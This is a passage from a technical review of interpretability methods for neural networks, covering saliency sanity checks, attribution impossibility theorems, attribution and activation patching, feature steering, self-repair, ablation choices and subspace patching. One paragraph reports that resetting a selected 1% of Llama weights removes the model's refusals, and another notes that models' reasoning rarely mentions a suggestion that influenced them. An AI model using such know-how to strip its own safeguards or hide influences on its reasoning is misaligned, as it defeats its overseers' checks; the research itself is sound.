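Long before these comparisons in language models, researchers tested scores on image classifiers, where a *saliency map* shows each pixel's score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimal test in which they replaced a model's trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, to see whether the map changed. For instance, the gradient of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. In a second test, they compared the maps with those from a model trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, didn't depend on the model's weights or its training data.

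*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weight test depends on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. Their maps highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random network. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. A pass is also only weak evidence that a method works, since a score can change with the weights and still fail to match the measured effect of an ablation.

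### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over a baseline distribution. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

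The main theorem is about how the output behaves as one input $x_j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value while the others stay fixed. It has two conditions:

- Input $j$ can take every value in some open interval that contains $[x_j-\delta,\,x_j+\delta]$, and the baseline distribution has positive probability inside the interval but outside $[x_j-\delta,\,x_j+\delta]$.
- The class of possible models includes every function that follows the behaviour in question for $x_j$ in that range and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy this.

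Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has, such as whether its output rises or falls with $x_j$. For each behaviour, take the user's lowest chance of being right across all models with that behaviour. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, which the user could achieve by tossing a coin.

The proof shows that a model in the class can combine any local behaviour with any score. Two functions of one input illustrate this:

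$$f_a(x)=\tfrac12x,\qquad f_b(x)=2x-3\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Both functions are 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$, so with a baseline of 0, any complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 in both. But near $x=2$ the first function has a slope of ½ and the second has a slope of −1, so their gradients differ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, one can always use the gradient to distinguish inputs to which a differentiable model is sensitive from inputs to which it is nearly insensitive.

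Setting $x$ to 0 lowers both functions by 1, which matches the score. The theorem is therefore no reason to reject complete scores as predictors of the effect of ablating an input to its baseline. With several inputs, however, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, and individual scores can differ from the ablation effects, as the table above shows.

The theorem describes the worst case, and attribution scores may be more reliable for a particular trained model. Most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For the functions $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, complete and linear scores have the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

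They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all, within 10% of the input's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both questions. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing it by running the model on changed inputs.

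*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a newer theorem about rankings across several models. It shows that no feature ranking is faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear. The proof assistant Lean has checked a version of the proof. As with the weight-based rankings above, retrained networks may rely on different inputs, so a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them. The theorem does not prevent the study of one fixed model.

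### The error of attribution patching

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of a language model and a task. For the five parts with the largest measured effects, the average error of the attribution scores was between 7% and 69% of the range of measured effects.

If patching changes a part's activation by $\delta$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, the error is approximately

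$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Most of this curvature comes from the later layers. Zhang and Wang found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the patched unit's own nonlinear function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Adding the curvature term to the estimate takes one more backward pass. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table shows some of the errors. In the "names" task, the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something, and in the "facts" task, it must recall a fact.

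| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow |

The single-step correction made the Pythia estimates much worse because the changes in activation were too large for it. In the saturation example, the corrected estimate is still 0 because the second derivative at $x=2$ is also zero. Splitting the move from 2 to 0 into five steps gives an estimated drop of 0.8.

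The errors of about 41% on facts are puzzling, because integrating the gradient along the path of a single part's patch should give the exact effect if the steps are small enough. Two different methods that follow this path ended with nearly the same error. Either ten steps are still far too few, or some of the error comes from another source, such as a mismatch between how the scores and the patches were calculated.

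Zhang and Wang also propose a way to find unreliable scores without activation patching. They divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every part with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. This threshold flagged 40% of all parts, and about two thirds of the flags were false alarms. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest measured effect on the names task but ranked 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

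### Effects that cancel within and between prompts

Attribution patching can also miss a part whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a part raises a logit by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Each pass leaves out a different set of indirect routes, which disrupts the cancellation. They highlight three units in Pythia-12B that ordinary attribution patching missed and this method recovered. Two of the three had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77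 among units with any direct effect.

Effects can also cancel when researchers average them over prompts. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a *cancellation ratio*. If $I_p$ is the effect of patching a part on prompt $p$, then

$$\text{cancellation ratio}=1-\frac{\big|\sum_p I_p\big|}{\sum_p|I_p|}$$

The cancellation ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. A head that raises the output by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of 0.5 and an average absolute effect of 2.5, so its cancellation ratio is 0.8.

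Kramár and colleagues found such cancellation often in their data, so they average the absolute values of the scores. This average shows how much a part matters but not in which direction, so the signed average is worth keeping too. Neither average is a good guide to a part that matters on only a few prompts, such as a unit that responds to one name. An auditor looking for rare behaviour therefore needs the scores for individual prompts.

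### Why natural activations don't determine the effect of an intervention

Many studies choose features without using gradients. They look for features whose activation rises and falls with a behaviour on ordinary prompts, then steer the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail. As in Raskutti and colleagues' example of two identical inputs, if two activations are equal on every ordinary prompt, the data can't show which one the output depends on, or what changing only one would do.

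Guo and colleagues' theorem makes this general. Let $V$ contain all directions that one can build from differences between naturally occurring activations, and let $\zeta$ be a vector at right angles to $V$. If $F$ is the output as a function of the activations and $x_1$ is one natural activation, then

$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta\cdot(x-x_1)$$

agrees with $F$ on all natural prompts. But an intervention that adds an average of $u$ to the activations has an effect that differs by $u\cdot\zeta$ between the two functions. If $u$ lies even partly outside $V$, this difference can be any number. Natural data then can't determine the size or even the sign of the effect, unless something rules out functions such as $F_\zeta$.

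In the experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside it. Someone with the model can get the missing information from its gradients.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sparse autoencoder features from one layer of each model and 11 tasks, such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. They compared the gradient with a *probe*, a simple model trained on activations. Their probe was a linear regression that predicted the language model's log-probability for the answer from how strongly the final token's activation pointed along a feature's direction.

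Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two predictions has exactly three sources:

- The response may be curved. If the output is flat at low and at high activations but jumps in between, the regression has a clear slope although the gradient is near zero on every prompt.
- The probe's input may vary together with other activations that the intervention leaves alone, as in the example of two equal activations.
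- The size of the edit may vary with the model's sensitivity. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 3 on half the prompts, and both are zero on the rest, ablating it lowers the output by 3 on average. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient gives only 1.5.

The next table compares the two predictions with the measured effects of ablating single features. The last column shows how much smaller the gradient's average error was than the probe's.

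| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 30% |

The probe used only the final token, where many features were never active, so it often predicted no effect. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, which helps explain why the probe scored worse than a coin toss. The gradient was much better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size, since the average error fell by only 11 to 30%.

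For small steering steps, the gradient was almost exact. When the researchers steered by as much as a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the measured response differed from the gradient by more than half the gradient's size for most features.

The choice of score also affected which features the researchers would have picked. The gradient ranked the feature with the largest measured response first in 16 of 28 comparisons at the highest observed activation. FDFI, a statistical method for finding important features from natural data, did so in three, and the size of the probe's coefficient did so in one. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language that people commonly speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first hardly changed the probability,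 while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common such a gap between rank and measured effect is.

### Scores that explain a probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got much less encouraging results with 32,768 sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small. They trained two probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer of 32 units, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive or negative. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, and compared the scores with the effects of steering each feature. They measured each effect as the change in the difference between GPT-2's own logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

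For the nonlinear probe, the three methods agreed fairly well across 116 features, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the steering effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and those with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them describes the model accurately.

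The averages over sentences explain part of the failure to predict direction. For the linear probe, all three methods give feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is the probe's weight and $\mu_j$ is the feature's average activation in a background sample. Averaged over the test sentences, this becomes

$$w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

Both averages come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between them is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. The plain weight $w_j$ doesn't have this problem, and its correlation with the direction of the steering effects was 0.41.

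Scores for individual sentences also predicted the direction of effects better than averaged scores did. In an ablation test restricted to active features, their correlation with the signed effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores were better at predicting the size of the effects, clearly so with the nonlinear probe (0.37 against 0.08).

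Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change the sentiment at a known place. They evaluated attribution scores by *AUROC*, the probability that a feature whose activation changed gets a higher score than one whose activation didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 when they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, but 0.520 when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion changes many features a little, which makes each change hard to detect. A feature for the deleted word is also inactive afterwards, so a score calculated on the edited sentence reflects little of the change.

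These results and those of Guo and colleagues can both be right because their scores measure different things. Guo and colleagues took gradients of the model's own output and then measured how interventions changed that same output. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored features by how much they contributed to a probe that predicts human labels, then deliberately measured the features' effect on GPT-2 instead. A feature that is more common in positive reviews can help the probe even if it doesn't affect whether GPT-2 favors "wonderful" or "awful". The choice of model can't explain the difference, since both studies included GPT-2 Small. In both studies, scores from a probe predicted the effects of interventions poorly. A direct test would be to take the gradient of the "wonderful" minus "awful" logit difference with respect to Xie and Al-Moubayed's features.

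A study of longer reasoning also found better agreement when the score and the ablation had the same target. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to judge ethical dilemmas, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They trained a small module to edit the residual stream so that a model behaved as if someone had added or removed the suggestion. They used integrated gradients to score each token's edit and then ablated ten edits per response. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. When they used only the size of the edit as the score, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.53.

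Five of the ten edits had the highest scores and five were random, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be among edits with similar scores. The scores also explain the trained module rather than the original model, so Im and colleagues used them only to form a hypothesis. High scores were concentrated on the question and on filler tokens such as spaces and line breaks, and activation patching in the original models confirmed that these tokens carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. This matters for monitoring because only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses explicitly mentioned the suggestion.

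### Scoring sets of parts

Researchers usually want a set of parts that together produce a behaviour, but when parts interact, those with the largest individual effects may not form the best set. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods for finding such sets. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep did best. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the two best attribution methods were a form of attribution patching and a variant that uses integrated gradients.

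The benchmark keeps the $k$ highest-scoring parts and replaces the activations of all others with their values on a different input. If $m_k$ is the resulting difference between the logits of the original answer and the alternative, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(k)=\frac{m_k-m_0}{m_{\text{all}}-m_0}$$

The main score is the area under this curve as the share of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%.

The method in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reached the top of the leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. It learns the scores by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random number of parts to keep, mixes the activations of low-scoring parts with their values on the other input, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step is equivalent to a version of gradient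 times input and, when averaged over the random choices, to a version of integrated gradients. The improvement over those methods therefore comes from the training steps after the first.

If the selected parts matched the intact model at every set size, their faithfulness would always be 1 and their total score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that they favour the original answer much more strongly than the whole model does, not that they reproduce the model unusually well. This is presumably because the method leaves out parts that work against that answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and gives too much weight to large sets. They therefore added a measure of how often the original answer still scores higher than the alternative, with more weight on small sets, and their method did well on that too. The benchmark also has a score for how closely a circuit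 matches the full model.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this method, because it learns a ranking rather than scores that have to add up to the output. The method also follows their advice to optimise directly for the task at hand. Arora and colleagues used it to select 1% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Resetting those weights to their values in the base model removed the model's refusals and preserved its other capabilities. Changing these weights is therefore sufficient to remove refusals, but changing a different set might work as well.

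### When a score can stand in for an intervention

A gradient-based score is a good substitute for an intervention when both concern the same output and the intervention is small enough for that output to respond almost linearly. Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching for attention heads and MLP units because they are numerous and their individual effects are fairly linear. Whole layers are few enough to patch one by one, and patching them makes larger changes, for which the approximation may be worse. The method also did noticeably worse on the names task when the researchers put activations from the original prompt into the altered one, rather than the reverse. They have no satisfactory explanation for this.

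Attribution scores and measured effects can still agree on which layers matter most. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that determine whether it prefers earlier or later rewards. Activation patching ranked the attention block in layer 24 first, followed by the MLPs in layers 35 and 31. On a different set of prompts, scores from a method based on integrated gradients also peaked at layer 24, with a second peak in layers 31 to 35. A probe was less useful for choosing where to intervene, because it was most accurate in layer 26, at 99.2%, while steering worked best in layers 19 to 22.

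Attribution scores are safer for choosing which parts to test than for reporting the size of an effect. Kramár and colleagues rank all parts by attribution patching and then run activation patching on the highest-ranked ones. This second step rules out parts with misleadingly high scores, but it misses those with misleadingly low scores because they are never tested.

To check for missed parts, the researchers patch random subsets of the parts outside the shortlist. For each part, they compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect of any missed part. The calculation assumes the effects of different parts roughly add up, so it can still miss parts that matter only in combination.

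## How interventions can mislead

The effects of removing inputs separately don't always sum to the effect of removing them together, even when there are only two. For example, $\max(x_1,x_2)$ and $x_1x_2$ both output 1 on the input (1, 1). If removing an input sets it to zero, the separate effects sum to 0 for the maximum and 2 for the product, but removing both inputs lowers each function's output by 1.

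| Quantity | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when one input is set to zero | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single drops | 0 | 2 |
| Drop when both inputs are set to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Rise when one input is added to (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Removing either input leaves the maximum unchanged, because the other input is enough, but reduces the product to zero, so the product's two single effects add up to twice its output. The Shapley values are the same for both functions because they average the effect of adding an input first and the effect of adding it last. These effects are 1 and 0 for the maximum and 0 and 1 for the product, so each input gets ½ in both cases.

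No single number per input settles such cases, because people need different answers for different jobs. The drop of 0 correctly predicts that the maximum will survive the loss of $x_1$. It would badly mislead someone who wanted to know which inputs to remove to stop the behaviour. What separates the two functions is their *interaction*:

$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

The interaction between the two parts is −1 for the maximum and 1 for the product. With more parts, every group of parts can have its own interaction, and testing every subset of $n$ parts takes $2^n$ runs per input. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs but about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets. Testing all the pairs is feasible, but it would miss a behaviour that any one of three heads can produce.

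Joint effects also occur in real models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads whose removal produces a target impairment. In 50 of 54 cases the search ended with two or more heads, none of which was enough alone, but this was guaranteed because the search added a second head only if no single head was enough. A test that restored the heads is more informative. The damaged models answered a median of 4 of 15 questions correctly. Restoring the best single head among those tested raised the median to 5.5, and restoring all the heads raised it to 8.

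### Self-repair

After an ablation, later parts of a model sometimes change their output in a way that makes up for the missing part, which is called *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues studied it by resample-ablating each attention block and each MLP in their 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. For most prompts and layers, the total effect on the top token's logit was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a part can also damage the later layers that use its output.

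Two reactions to ablation explain the gap between a block's direct and total effects. Ablating the attention block in layer 18 on one prompt made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more to the logit. Late MLPs, which often lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A block there with a direct effect of 10 would have a total effect of only about 3.

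Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a block's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the logit it restored. An earlier study had suggested that models learn self-repair from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary, because their model compensated despite being trained without it.

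Ablating a whole block is a large change, so smaller ablations might have cleaner effects. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models, on general text instead of factual prompts. They measured

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

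Part of the effect came from the final normalisation, which amplifies the remaining contributions when an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this amplification made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat the figure as rough because dividing by a small direct effect can produce extreme ratios.

They also found MLP units that normally oppose a head and oppose it less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the unit that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Different units compensated on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

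Self-repair matters less for deciding whether a head belongs in a circuit than for measuring its effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts are usually far more important than the rest, so they still stand out even when ablation shows only part of their effect. Parts near the cut-off for inclusion are more likely to be misclassified.

### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Measured self-repair can be positive even when nothing takes over the missing part's job. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit and a later unit responds to the head by subtracting 7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 3. The formula counts 7 as self-repair, although no backup component has become active. The drop of 3 is the head's correct total effect, but the head's own contribution is 10.

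Opposition of this kind is common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity averaged about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show the pattern.

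To test whether one layer was responding to the layer before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of the earlier layer's output reached the later one. Doubling that output made the later layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it entirely could make the later layer add something in the direction of the missing output, especially in early layers. They caution that removal puts the model in states that don't occur in normal use, so this reversal may have a different cause from the usual opposition.

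In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to determine whether a backup switches on or opposition was already there. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP units carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the answer. They varied the true-or-false signal in these core units with a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the units have their normal activations, at −1 they have those from the paired statement, and at 0 they are halfway between. They then measured how much each later part $r$ contributed to the correct answer.

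A backup that waits for the signal to disappear would contribute nothing extra at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the part already opposes the core's signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal reduces that opposition. Of 81 later parts, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

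This is good evidence that much of what looked like repair in this task was a drop in opposition from other parts. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. The evidence for this wider claim comes mainly from one true-or-false task and from parts chosen because they write words related to truth or falsity. The only other task was the names task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the line.

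The two studies' findings on normalisation also differ. In the parts that Ahmad and colleagues checked, it explained at most 4.5% of the change. The difference may be due to the studies' different interventions. Replacing a unit's activation with its value on the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, while removing a head's output often does.

### Zero, mean or another input's value

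Each of the three common replacement values can create a state that the model never enters on real inputs:

- A unit that is always between 3 and 5 never produces the zero that zero ablation gives it.
- A unit that is always either 0 or 10 never produces its average of 5.
- Resampling gives the part a value that does occur, but combines it with activations from another prompt that may never occur alongside it.

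Training doesn't prepare a model for such combinations, so the unfamiliar state may cause part of the measured damage. The massive activations described earlier are an extreme case, because zeroing them can severely damage a model that works normally when they are set to their average. Resampling also adds noise, which McGrath and colleagues reduced by averaging over replacements from 15 other prompts.

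Ahmad and colleagues' dose shows how much the choice can matter. If a unit has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on the opposite one, with midpoint $m$, replacing its activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

Suppose the unit's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Replacing it with 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−2) = −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong.

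Mean ablation can also mislead. If the average activation over all prompts is 4, replacing the activation with 4 completely removes the signal for this pair. For another pair with activations of 4.6 and 4.4, the same replacement gives a dose of −5, which strongly reverses the signal instead of removing it.

Rushing and Nanda compared resampling, mean and zero ablation on a head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Ablation reduced the divisor in the final normalisation on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and all of them with zero. A smaller divisor amplifies the remaining logits. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No later attention head or MLP could have compensated, so the change in normalisation must have caused the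 increase.

They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation. However, holding it fixed would remove the main route by which the entropy neurons described earlier affect the output.

### Patching one direction inside a layer

Researchers often want to patch a single feature, not a whole layer. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, they change only the amount of $v$ in the activation vector $h$, setting it to the amount in the vector $h'$ from another input:

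$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can give a misleading result with a network that copies its input:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3=x$$

Consider a network with three hidden units whose output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The unit $h_1$ follows the input but has no connection to the output. The unit $h_2$ is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the signal. When the input is $x=1$ and activations are patched in from $x'=5$, patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1. But patching along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the two units, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output the network gives for $x'$.

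Patching $h_3$ gives exactly this result, even though $h_3$ hasn't changed. Because $h_1$ differs, the patch moves $h_2$ to a value it never takes on real inputs, and $h_2$ then changes the output.

The MLPs in GPT-2 Small have room for such directions. Each has 3,072 units but writes to a residual stream with 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the names task, where the model has to track which of two names comes first. They chose an MLP that sits between the heads that write this information and the heads that use it, and that earlier work had found unimportant. They then trained a direction in its activations so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name.

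The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and how often it made the model choose the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
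| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half the model's preference. Most of that direction's effect disappeared when its disconnected part was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues think it faithfully represents the name's position.

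They mention that the MLP result may also be described as two directions that both carry the information but normally cancel, so that patching only one stops them from cancelling. They find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such pairs.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion because they see it as a fact about how networks spread information over many units. They argue that the test, which removes the disconnected part and patches again, also rejects the direction $h_3$ that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Removing the disconnected part of that direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

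This counterexample depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector. Rescaling gives (0, 0.894, 0.447), and patching along this vector gives 5. This removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make it larger. But the mixed direction also leads to this vector, so it passes the test too. With only one output, the test can't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction in their small network is artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the directions.

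The objections to the experiments are stronger. GPT-2 is right on about 92% of the names prompts, so Wu and colleagues interpret a patch that changes only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues defend measuring the change in the model's preference instead. They argue that several parts often share a task, and that three patches of this strength could together change the answer. On either interpretation, the MLP direction is poor evidence for where the model stores the name's position.

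Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may force one answer, much as Drori's search found circuits for a task the model had never learned. Testing the direction on new facts would help rule this out. Patching the whole layer is another useful comparison, because if patching the direction changes the answer and patching the whole layer doesn't, the difference needs an explanation.

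### Locating a fact and editing it

Locating a fact in a model doesn't necessarily reveal where to edit it. Earlier work used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, to choose a layer and then edited one of its weight matrices. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the tracing results didn't predict where editing would work, and that edits could succeed in layers where tracing gave no sign of the fact.

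In the copying network, patching $h_2$ from any other input has no effect, since $h_2$ is always zero. Yet raising the weight between $x$ and $h_2$ from 0 to 1 makes the network output $3x$ instead of $x$. Patching shows which parts carry the information now, but an edit can also change the output through a part that doesn't yet carry it.

Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the usual kind of weight edit, which adds a *rank-one* matrix (one column vector times one row vector) to the weights. Such an edit can therefore work through a dormant route, which would explain Hase and colleagues' finding. Makelov and colleagues' experimental evidence is less secure than their algebra because it comes from the factual-recall test that Wu and colleagues criticised.

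A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and an edit may still work in a layer where the fact wasn't found. Someone who wants to change a model has to compare the edits themselves, including their effects on related facts. Other researchers have found that these related facts often fail to change as they should.

### Requiring both removal and recovery

One way to guard against these errors is to require several interventions to give consistent results. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* for attention heads that respond to the balance of evidence in a prompt. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. They wanted to explain $\Delta$, the change in the model's preference between two answer words.

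They zero-ablated a set of heads and measured how much of the effect remained, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$. They also replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from the opposite type of prompt and measured the resulting change, $\Gamma$. This gives two scores:

$$\text{removal}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|},\qquad \text{recovery}=1-\frac{|\Delta-\Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

The recovery score also falls when a patch changes the output too much. Li and colleagues patched from many Bs to few and from few to many, then averaged the two scores. They selected heads by adding one at a time to a set and testing the whole set together.

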